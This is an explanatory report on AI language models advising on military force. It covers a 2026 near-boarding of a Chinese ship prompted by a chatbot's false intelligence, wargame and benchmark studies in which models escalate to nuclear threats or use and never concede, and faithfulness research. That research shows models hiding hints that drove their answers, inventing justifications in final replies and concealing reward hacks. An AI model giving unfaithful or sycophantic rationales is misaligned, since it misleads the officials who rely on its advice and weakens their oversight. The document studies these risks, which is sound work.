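# AI-written strategic rationales and their effect on human decision-makers

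## AI advice on the use of force and the reasons that come with it

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Military staffs now use such models to sift intelligence, flag targets and draft plans. A model used this way is an AI adviser, meaning that it gives a human decision-maker an assessment or a recommendation but cannot act on it. AI advisers are a kind of decision-support system, which is any software that offers information or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Older systems, such as radar displays and campaign simulations, give a reading or a number. A language model also writes reasons, in the prose of a capable staff officer. Whether or not those reasons describe what produced the advice, they may move an official toward escalation, which is any step, from a threat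 to nuclear use, that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict.

The closest public example dates from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials investigated the report further and found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One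 source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence in more detail. The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

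The other press accounts all rely on CNN's, which relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer or described how the analyst and superior officers read it. The case is decent evidence that a false assessment from a model can come close to setting off an armed operation, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasons persuaded anyone. In the published accounts, the chatbot answered a question about cargo, and people concluded that the ship had to be stopped.

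### From source data to the official

Several hand-offs lie between a ship's manifest and an order to board, and at each of them the next reader loses sight of something.

The path starts with source data such as manifests, intercepts, satellite images and press reports. Whoever collected an item usually knows when and how it came in and how far to trust it. The analyst, or the software, passes some of this material to the model, and whatever they leave out cannot affect the model's output. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on the safety of military decision-support systems, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) want commanders to ask how the data behind a system was collected and how often anyone updates it. Those questions are harder to answer for readers further along the path.

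The model then turns the input into an answer, and the analyst sees only the answer, not the computation. A single answer does not show which item in the input influenced it most, or whether a second run would give the same answer.

An AI adviser's answer may be only an assessment ("these are centrifuge parts"), or it may also recommend which option to choose. In military planning, the options are usually courses of action, which are alternative plans that a staff offers. When the AI firmly recommends one plan, the reader can't tell how close the second choice came, and the reader doesn't see any plan that the AI never generated.

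The adviser's recommendation comes with a rationale, the written reasons for it. The loss is easiest to miss here because the reader seems to be gaining information. A feature of the input or the model is a decision driver if changing it changes the recommendation. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it names the actual drivers. Nobody can judge this from the prose, since an unfaithful rationale can be as coherent as a faithful one. A counterfactual test gives better evidence. The tester changes one fact in the input, runs the model again and observes whether the recommendation and the rationale change. This requires the model and the original input, and a reader further along the path will often have neither.

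Next, someone on the staff condenses the output into a summary. The summary leaves out the prompt, tends to leave out the hedges, and may leave out any sign that AI was involved. The ship incident is good evidence for this step. According to Schuler, the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they went back to the underlying material.

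The official who makes the final decision reads a page or two, perhaps from several agencies at once. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of papers on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) point out that the US intelligence community comprises 18 organisations, many of them protective of their independence and likely to adopt their own AI systems. A president could receive competing machine-made assessments, or one paper that blends them. Erskine and Miller do not discuss the possibility that two agencies could consult the same model and send up matching reports, which would look to the president like independent confirmation.

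### Three separate failures

AI advice on the use of force can go wrong because the recommendation is wrong, the rationale is unfaithful, or the reader trusts it too much. Each problem can occur without the others, as an invented case shows, but people tend to call them all "AI error".

Suppose a patrol boat stops answering its radio near a disputed reef. The staff gives an AI adviser two facts: a storm is crossing the area, and a rival navy's destroyer is sixty miles away. They ask it whether to send a rescue helicopter or warships. The helicopter is the right choice because the storm has broken the boat's antenna, but nobody knows about the antenna yet.

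In one version, the adviser recommends warships and cites the destroyer as its reason. The recommendation is wrong, but the rationale is faithful, because the adviser switches to the helicopter if the destroyer is removed from the input. The duty officer calls the weather station, doubts the advice and sends the helicopter.

In another version, the adviser recommends the helicopter and cites the storm, but this time it makes the same recommendation when the storm is removed from the prompt. It switches to the warships when they are listed first, so the recommendation depends on the order of the options, which the rationale does not mention. The officer confirms the storm independently and sends the helicopter because of it, which is a sound reason but not the one behind the model's recommendation.

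Suppose the adviser recommends the helicopter because of the storm, and a counterfactual test would confirm this. The officer signs without reading, and would have approved warships just as readily.

The helicopter takes off every time, so someone reviewing only the outcomes would find nothing to correct. A wrong recommendation does harm when the reader accepts it, and an unfaithful rationale makes that more likely. This is true even of a diligent reader, who spends the available time checking on a storm that had nothing to do with the advice.

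Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is a much stricter standard than trusting the machine more or trusting it less. Experiments at West Point and in Israel offer evidence on which of these patterns soldiers and officers show.

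The model can also reinforce the reader's error. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. An analyst who already suspects nuclear cargo, and reveals this in the question, may get agreement back with a rationale that cites only the manifest. The rationale then omits the analyst's suspicion, even though it influenced the answer. Defense One (2026) reported on Princeton research which found that sycophantic chatbots give users false confidence and keep them confined to their existing biases. It also reported on Wharton research which found that users of language models spend less and less time scrutinising results. As reported there, neither finding came from analysts at work.

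The assessment in the ship incident was wrong, but it is impossible to tell without the text whether it also included an unfaithful rationale. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That may well be true of the analyst, but it fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well. According to CNN, officials learned only late that AI had helped produce the report, so until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work.

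### Who uses AI advisers now

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for secure chatbots that includes a government version of Google's Gemini. *Military expert gives insight on Department of War's new AI tool* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents the rollout partly as a way for personnel to gain experience with the technology in a secure setting. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy. The memo announcing it promised leading models to three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which quotes the memo by way of CNN. That figure is the intended reach and does not show how many personnel consult a model before advising on the use of force.

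CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that US forces also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, for the opening attack on Iran, though the Pentagon had not said exactly how. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several sources who said that tools like Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Much of that data runs through software from contractors such as Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence and targeting on one screen. An author said in a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment that Maven is now in every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber. It is disputed whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab on the war's first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame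 for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say it did not.

The military's AI supplier can change while the work continues. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon called for Anthropic's tools to be removed from military operations within six months. An internal memo described in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* hinted that those tools were used in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted all the companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". Redundancy is sensible procurement, but it also means that two reports in the same format may come from different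 models, and that a test of one AI adviser may no longer apply a few months later. Schuler reports CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

Most of these uses are in intelligence, targeting and administration. There is little, if any, public evidence that a head of government has weighed a model's recommendation to go to war, and the debate about that prospect goes beyond what has been documented.

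### Is a human in the loop enough?

Erskine and Miller make the fullest case for worry. They say most debate about military AI concerns battlefield weapons and targeting, and they want attention to shift to how leaders decide whether to fight at all. AI could enter that decision through automated self-defence, where a machine's response starts a war, or through decision-support systems that inform a human choice. They call more direct use of such systems in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", because AI already supports high-stakes decisions in medicine, aviation and criminal justice, because states fear falling behind rivals, and because technology companies now have a commercial interest in military work. They concede that this prediction is speculative.

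Governments have responded to the nuclear version of this problem by promising to keep a human in the loop, so that no action is taken without a person's decision. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to this for nuclear use in November 2024. Erskine and Miller think the promise leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a leader may formally make the decision but do little more than endorse outputs that nobody in the room can understand or audit. They expect fluent models to make this worse, since users who mistake imitation for judgment will defer more readily than they would from automation bias alone.

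They group the consequences under four "complications". First, deterrence relies on each side assuming that fear and restraint guide the other's choices, and machine advice can make that assumption false. Simulated crises in which language models escalate are relevant to the same worry. Second, officials who rely on machines may lose the expertise to overrule them. Third, a state that cannot reconstruct why it went to war cannot justify the decision to its citizens or to other states. Fourth, institutions change as they adopt these systems. International rules have mostly dealt with weapons. The political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 treats military AI as a matter of weapons systems, although a blueprint that 61 states supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul mentions miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

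The weakest part of Erskine and Miller's argument is their claim that language models possess no judgment or understanding and "always make things up". That claim is contested, and the argument does not need it. Even a model that reasons well can be wrong about a cargo, and an official three hand-offs away is no better able to notice the error.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not explain how uncertain their sources were or even ask where the data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data originated. Keating compares the incident with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile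 launch to be false and did not pass it on. Petrov knew the warning came from a computer, but an official reading a staff summary may not know that a machine produced it.

Others expect training and good design to contain the problem. Probasco and colleagues see "nothing inherently inappropriate" in using language models for decision support, provided that developers and commanders confine each system to defined tasks and test it on them. They object to the all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends orders to drones, in a conversational style that invites the operator to treat it as a companion. They also want extra scrutiny for systems that predict human behaviour, because some uncertainty will remain however much data the system has. In the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce, Vold argues that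 decision-support systems could improve commanders' reasoning by narrowing and ranking courses of action and by offsetting fatigue. Heng, who shares the concern about automation bias, wants governments to train decision-makers and restructure the settings they work in, so that someone questions groupthink.

These remedies work better at some stages than at others. Training can help an analyst who knows that a chatbot wrote the answer. It helps much less when a commander receives the same answer formatted as an ordinary intelligence report, unless the report is also labeled as AI-written and lets the commander trace its sources.

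## What language models recommend in a crisis

There is almost no public record of what AI advisers have recommended in real crises, so the evidence comes from hypothetical ones. Researchers write a scenario, give a model a list of actions, and score the one it picks. They repeat the scenario because the model may choose differently each time. These experiments cover only the recommendation, which is one step between the source data and the official, and no official reads the output and acts on it.

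Most of these experiments also have the model act as a state's leader rather than as an adviser. The model is given a rival and often something to win, and its choices take effect in the game without anyone's approval. A model that fires a missile when playing a reckless premier might or might not advise a real staff officer to wait. Each experiment tests only one of the two roles, so applying results from the games to advice means assuming that the model would behave similarly in both.

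### How researchers measure escalation

Later work builds on a simulation designed by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes in detail. Eight "nation agents", all run by the same model but each with its own history and objectives, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. At the end of each day, a language model updated the state of the world for the next. Every action had a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three opening situations (neutral, an invasion, a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate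 a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with players simulated by language models in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both 2024 studies are several generations old, and the main 2026 experiments had no human comparison group.

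Because nuclear action scores 60, one strike can raise the average score as much as a long series of smaller provocations, so the average alone doesn't show which occurred. Recent studies mostly count how often a model reaches a threshold, such as making its first nuclear threat. This rate is easier to interpret, but it depends heavily on whether researchers count whole games or single choices.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

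Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting line, to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. Occasionally, the software replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three options higher on this scale, to simulate an accident.

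Published accounts of the results conflict. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) attaches the 95% to signalling in its headline, to threats of nuclear strikes in its opening sentence, and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne further down. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that at least one side signalled in 95% of games. Payne's paper gives these figures:

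| Level reached | How often in 21 games |
|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) by at least one side | Every game |
| Nuclear signalling by both sides | 95% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or above) by at least one side | 95% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | Three times: Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice |

The figure for tactical use may be too high. Payne counts every choice at 450 or above, but that includes threatening major cities at 850 and issuing a final warning at 950. A model that jumped from conventional fighting straight to 850 would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that lacked the full effect the rules allow once someone has used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them,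 actual use would drop from 20 of the 21 games to 17, or 81%, so nuclear use was common on either count. The one game that stayed below 450 was a 40-turn match in which GPT-5.2 played itself.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more habitual than counting by choice. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so each game gave roughly 31 chances to use nuclear weapons. If each model used them on only 2% of its choices, independently each time, about 47% of games that long would contain nuclear use.

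GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. It reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concedes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the tournament cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. In one scenario, the model read that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was partly just competent play.

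Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. This is worrying for anyone who wants advice, because if an adviser also avoids concessions, the official may never see one among the courses of action.

### Models asked for a recommendation

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark comes closest to testing a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI released it in August 2026. Two international relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios. In each one, the model has to recommend a course of action for a state, and the researchers substitute different real states into the same situation. Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, another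 state's nuclear programme, and whether to pursue nuclear weapons.

The researchers varied the states and added framing sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The researchers shuffled the options on every run and asked for a short rationale with each answer.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8% of responses from ERNIE 4.5 and 23% from GLM-4.7, both Chinese models, and the other six fell in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most polarised, recommending both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any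 other model.

Restraint in a crisis did not always extend to arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined it about 70% of the time. Every model advised states against pursuing nuclear weapons in at least 99% of responses.

The benchmark has no correct answers or expert responses, so it cannot show whether 23% is too high. The fixed answer options also distort some results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms-control responses. All 14 of those arms-control responses proposed cooperation with conditions, so part of the models' apparent opposition to arms control comes from having only yes or no as options. Models may also answer differently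 when they recognise a test.

### What shifts a recommendation

Giving a model the same prompt again often changes its recommendation. Models gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
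|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The options also changed order between runs, so some of this disagreement could come from a preference for a position in the list, such as the first. That preference looks small, since models in the escalation scenarios picked each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, against an expected 20% with no preference. Jensen and colleagues report that Shrivastava and colleagues had already found, in military crisis simulations, that rerunning or rewording a prompt changes a model's decisions.

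The share of nuclear recommendations also varied by country. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% when the acting state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. This may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, which had the second-highest share at 20%, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses with China as the acting state cited its policy of no first use.

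An earlier CSIS benchmark, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark (2025), had the opposite result for the United States. It tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, the models chose most aggressively when they were assigned the United States or the United Kingdom, and the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two benchmarks used different models and different sets of options, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general rule that models are hawkish on behalf of one country.

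Framing had a modest effect in the nuclear benchmark. When Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a much larger effect in a game about American pressure to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds, so this is again evidence about models as players. In the English-language games, 10.7% of choices were escalatory under a neutral prompt, 10.9% under a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and 28.6% under a prompt that presented American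 coercion as a real possibility. All eight models became more escalatory under the coercive framing, Claude Opus 4.7 only slightly and Kimi K2.6 the most.

"Escalation" in this game covers military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance, so the 28.6% is not comparable with a rate of nuclear threats. Adl and Williams's own check labels 317 of the 2,572 English games as output from a mock program rather than real models, and their sample size implies that they included those games in the analysis. The software also recorded a friendly bilateral offer whenever a call to a model failed. Unless these records are concentrated in one condition, they would do more to obscure the difference between framings than to create it. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

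The choice of model, the acting state and the framing are all decision drivers, and so, in effect, is the luck of the run.

### Can the user fix it?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over escalation is premature, because users with no technical training can reduce escalation. They replayed Rivera's game from the neutral opening with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two kinds of intervention, running each version ten times.

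Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, reduced escalation. Going from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96, and going down to 0.01 cut it by 48%. Adding a short instruction to the prompt also reduced escalation. When the model had to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against unwanted reactions from adversaries, the score fell by 28%. When it had to write about de-escalation strategies, the score fell by 57% and the model took no nuclear actions. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

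These are large reductions for very little effort. Elbaum and Panter call their test hard because Mistral-7B had less safety training than the models in Rivera's study. That's reasonable, but an erratic model also has more room to improve, and the same percentages may not apply to a current frontier model.

Lowering the temperature is the weaker of the two remedies. A low setting makes a model stick to its likeliest answer, which helps if the escalation comes from occasional odd choices but makes threats more consistent if the likeliest answer is a threat. Consistency did not mean restraint in the nuclear benchmark either, where Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often. In the earlier CSIS benchmark, models differed widely even at a temperature of 0.

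The de-escalation prompt works because it points the model toward restraint. It is good evidence that a careful user can steer a model that way, but the Greenland game suggests that a user who describes the situation in coercive terms can steer it away from restraint, perhaps without meaning to. An analyst who already expects an attack is unlikely to ask for de-escalation strategies first.

A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game does not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, and in some crises a credible threat prevents a war. Their results weaken the argument that language models should be kept out of national security work because they inevitably escalate, but the results don't show that a staff can rely on a model's recommendations.

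### Where the escalation comes from

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until it is close to defeat. Panda and Reddie, who both work on nuclear wargames, point to the text that models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts seldom appear in the documents that models learn from.

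In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games. They set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict went nuclear.

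League and Dawson ran each version of their games only a few times, and they regard the origin of the escalation as unknown. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players started without set goals and could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They don't know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only those two features.

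The other studies are partly consistent with their suspicion. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and GPT-5.2 escalated most when a deadline made defeat final. The nuclear benchmark sets no victory condition, and models recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. But they still recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of responses, and GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE on identical prompts. The test's structure cannot explain that difference, so at least part of the tendency to escalate must come from the models. Giving a model a goal may amplify that tendency. This would matter for AI advisers as well as players, because a staff that asks for a course of action normally states the commander's goal.

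League and Dawson also ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game. They interpreted this as reciting history instead of reasoning about the situation. A model that does this could give the same advice in every crisis that resembles a famous one.

### A rationale for either option

The nuclear benchmark asked for a rationale with every answer, so a model that recommended a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next had to justify both. On 42% of escalation prompts, DeepSeek recommended nuclear options in some runs and non-nuclear options in others. Those prompts accounted for 78% of its nuclear recommendations. Jensen and colleagues measured how stable the choices were but did not measure the persuasiveness of the rationales.

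Payne's transcripts give a better idea of how the models write. In one game GPT-5.2 wrote, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." On the last turn of another game, which it was losing, it called nuclear use extremely dangerous, argued that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and chose a tactical nuclear strike. Either passage could appear in a staff paper. The two situations differed, so GPT-5.2 was not necessarily inconsistent. The benchmark is stronger evidence that a model will argue for incompatible options on the same facts.

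The wording of a rationale can also be milder than the action it supports. Adl and Williams describe a game in which Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, escalated more than any other player in a selection of 120 games while citing legal norms and telling few detectable lies. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro invited dialogue and added that "unilateral action remains an option". Adl and Williams chose that selection for its narrative interest, so these cases do not show how common the pattern is. However, a rationale can evidently recommend coercion even when a reader who checks it for false statements finds almost none.

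Suppose an AI model would recommend a nuclear threat in two runs out of five and restraint in the other three. A staff officer who asks once receives one of these recommendations, with an argument for it and no mention of the other. Even if the officer finds the argument sound and it reflects how the model reached its answer, the officer would have to ask again to learn that the model could easily have recommended the other option.

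## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a model given identical facts argues for a nuclear threat in one run and for restraint in the next, the cause of the difference may not appear in either argument. Research on faithfulness examines whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its recommendation. Nearly all of the experiments use exam questions and prediction tasks rather than crises, and none involve officials.

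### Where a rationale comes from

A language model produces its reasons by the same word-by-word prediction as everything else it writes, and no separate step checks them against the computation that produced the recommendation. Staff papers often open with the recommendation, and a model that follows this format writes "send the warships" before it writes the reasons. Those written reasons can't have caused the recommendation, although both may come from the same computation.

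Many current models also write out lengthy reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they write the memo for the reader. This reasoning can shape the recommendation because it comes first, but it is generated text, not a record of the model's computation. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answers would change. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

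An official usually sees only the memo. Only the analyst who ran the query sees the AI's reasoning, if the software displays it at all. Studying that reasoning may therefore reveal little about the memo.

### Planting a cue and counting

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it represents the model's reasoning. Readers can judge whether an explanation is convincing, but its accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's true reasons and compare them with the stated ones (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

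Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by introducing a factor that changes its decision, then checking whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example. A model classifies the motive of Jordan, a colleague who stays late at work, as generosity. When the tester adds the word "secretly", the classification changes to taking credit. If nothing else changed, the added word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation that still describes Jordan as generous doesn't match the new classification.

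Over many questions this gives a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers where the text mentions the cue) ÷ (all answers that the cue changed)

If a planted cue changes 200 out of 1,000 answers and the text mentions the cue in 50 of those 200, the disclosure rate is 25%. This rate excludes the 800 unchanged answers because there was no influence to report.

The ratio covers only the cue that the tester planted, so a model could disclose every planted hint but never that it treats North Korea differently from the United States. The ratio also misses the opposite error, in which the text cites a fact that had no effect, and cases where the text mentions a cue without indicating that it mattered ("the professor prefers B, but the evidence also points to B").

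A model may also change its recommendation between identical runs, as models in the nuclear benchmark often did. A tester who planted one cue and ran such a model once would often attribute a change to the cue when it would have happened anyway. Testers can avoid this error by removing the randomness or by running each version many times.

### What the hint experiments found

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing features to difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority figure. According to Young, these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

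These models predate the ones trained to reason at length, which might have been more forthcoming. Anthropic tested that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two collections of academic exam questions, and planted six types of hint:

- an authority's opinion
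- an earlier answer for the model to stay consistent with
- a visual pattern
- an answer in the question's metadata
- information about how a grader would score the question
- an answer obtained without authorisation

When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded good outcomes raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit the hints for reward, the model mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

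Two models are a small sample. Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight models, asking each 498 questions with the same six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge that they had stuck to an earlier answer (35.5%) or deferred to an authority (53.9%). Both situations resemble ordinary staff work, in which an analyst may ask the same chatbot again or inadvertently include a superior's opinion in the question.

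The exact percentages are less reliable than the spread. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that the classifiers hardly agreed at all on deference to authority.

### The reasoning and the memo compared

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), comes closer to the official's position because it scores the reasoning and the visible answer separately. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 responses where the 12 models had chosen the wrong answer the hint pointed to.

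| Where the hint words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About a third of the visible answers contained any trace of the hint, compared with almost nine-tenths of the reasoning texts. The reasoning-only share varied widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

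The 55.4% almost certainly overstates how often a memo would mislead. The models that omitted most usually showed only a letter as their answer, which gives no reasons and so can't give false ones. An analyst who asked for a rationale would get more. The search also included common words such as "consistent" and "source", which can turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. And Young counted any response that matched the hinted wrong answer, even if the model would have made that mistake without the hint, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary errors that the hint didn't cause.

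The individual transcripts are more useful here than the totals. In its reasoning on a medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its visible answer instead defended option D and claimed that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That mechanism never appeared in the reasoning, but a reader who saw only the answer would take it for applied medical knowledge. Overall, DeepSeek-R1 was among the models most likely to mention a hint openly. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning, "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Young read just over 60 cases this closely and does not estimate how common invented justifications are.

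Young suspects that training is responsible. If training rewards only the final answer, a model may learn to use hints in its reasoning but leave them out of a polished reply. The study did not test this hypothesis.

### When training acts on the reasoning

If the reasoning discloses more than the memo, an auditor could read the reasoning instead. Training can spoil that option, as a result Google published in October 2026 shows. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, estimates what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning a model writes. The analysis counts reward hacks, which are ways to earn a good score without doing the task as intended. It uses a small training run that fed into no production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

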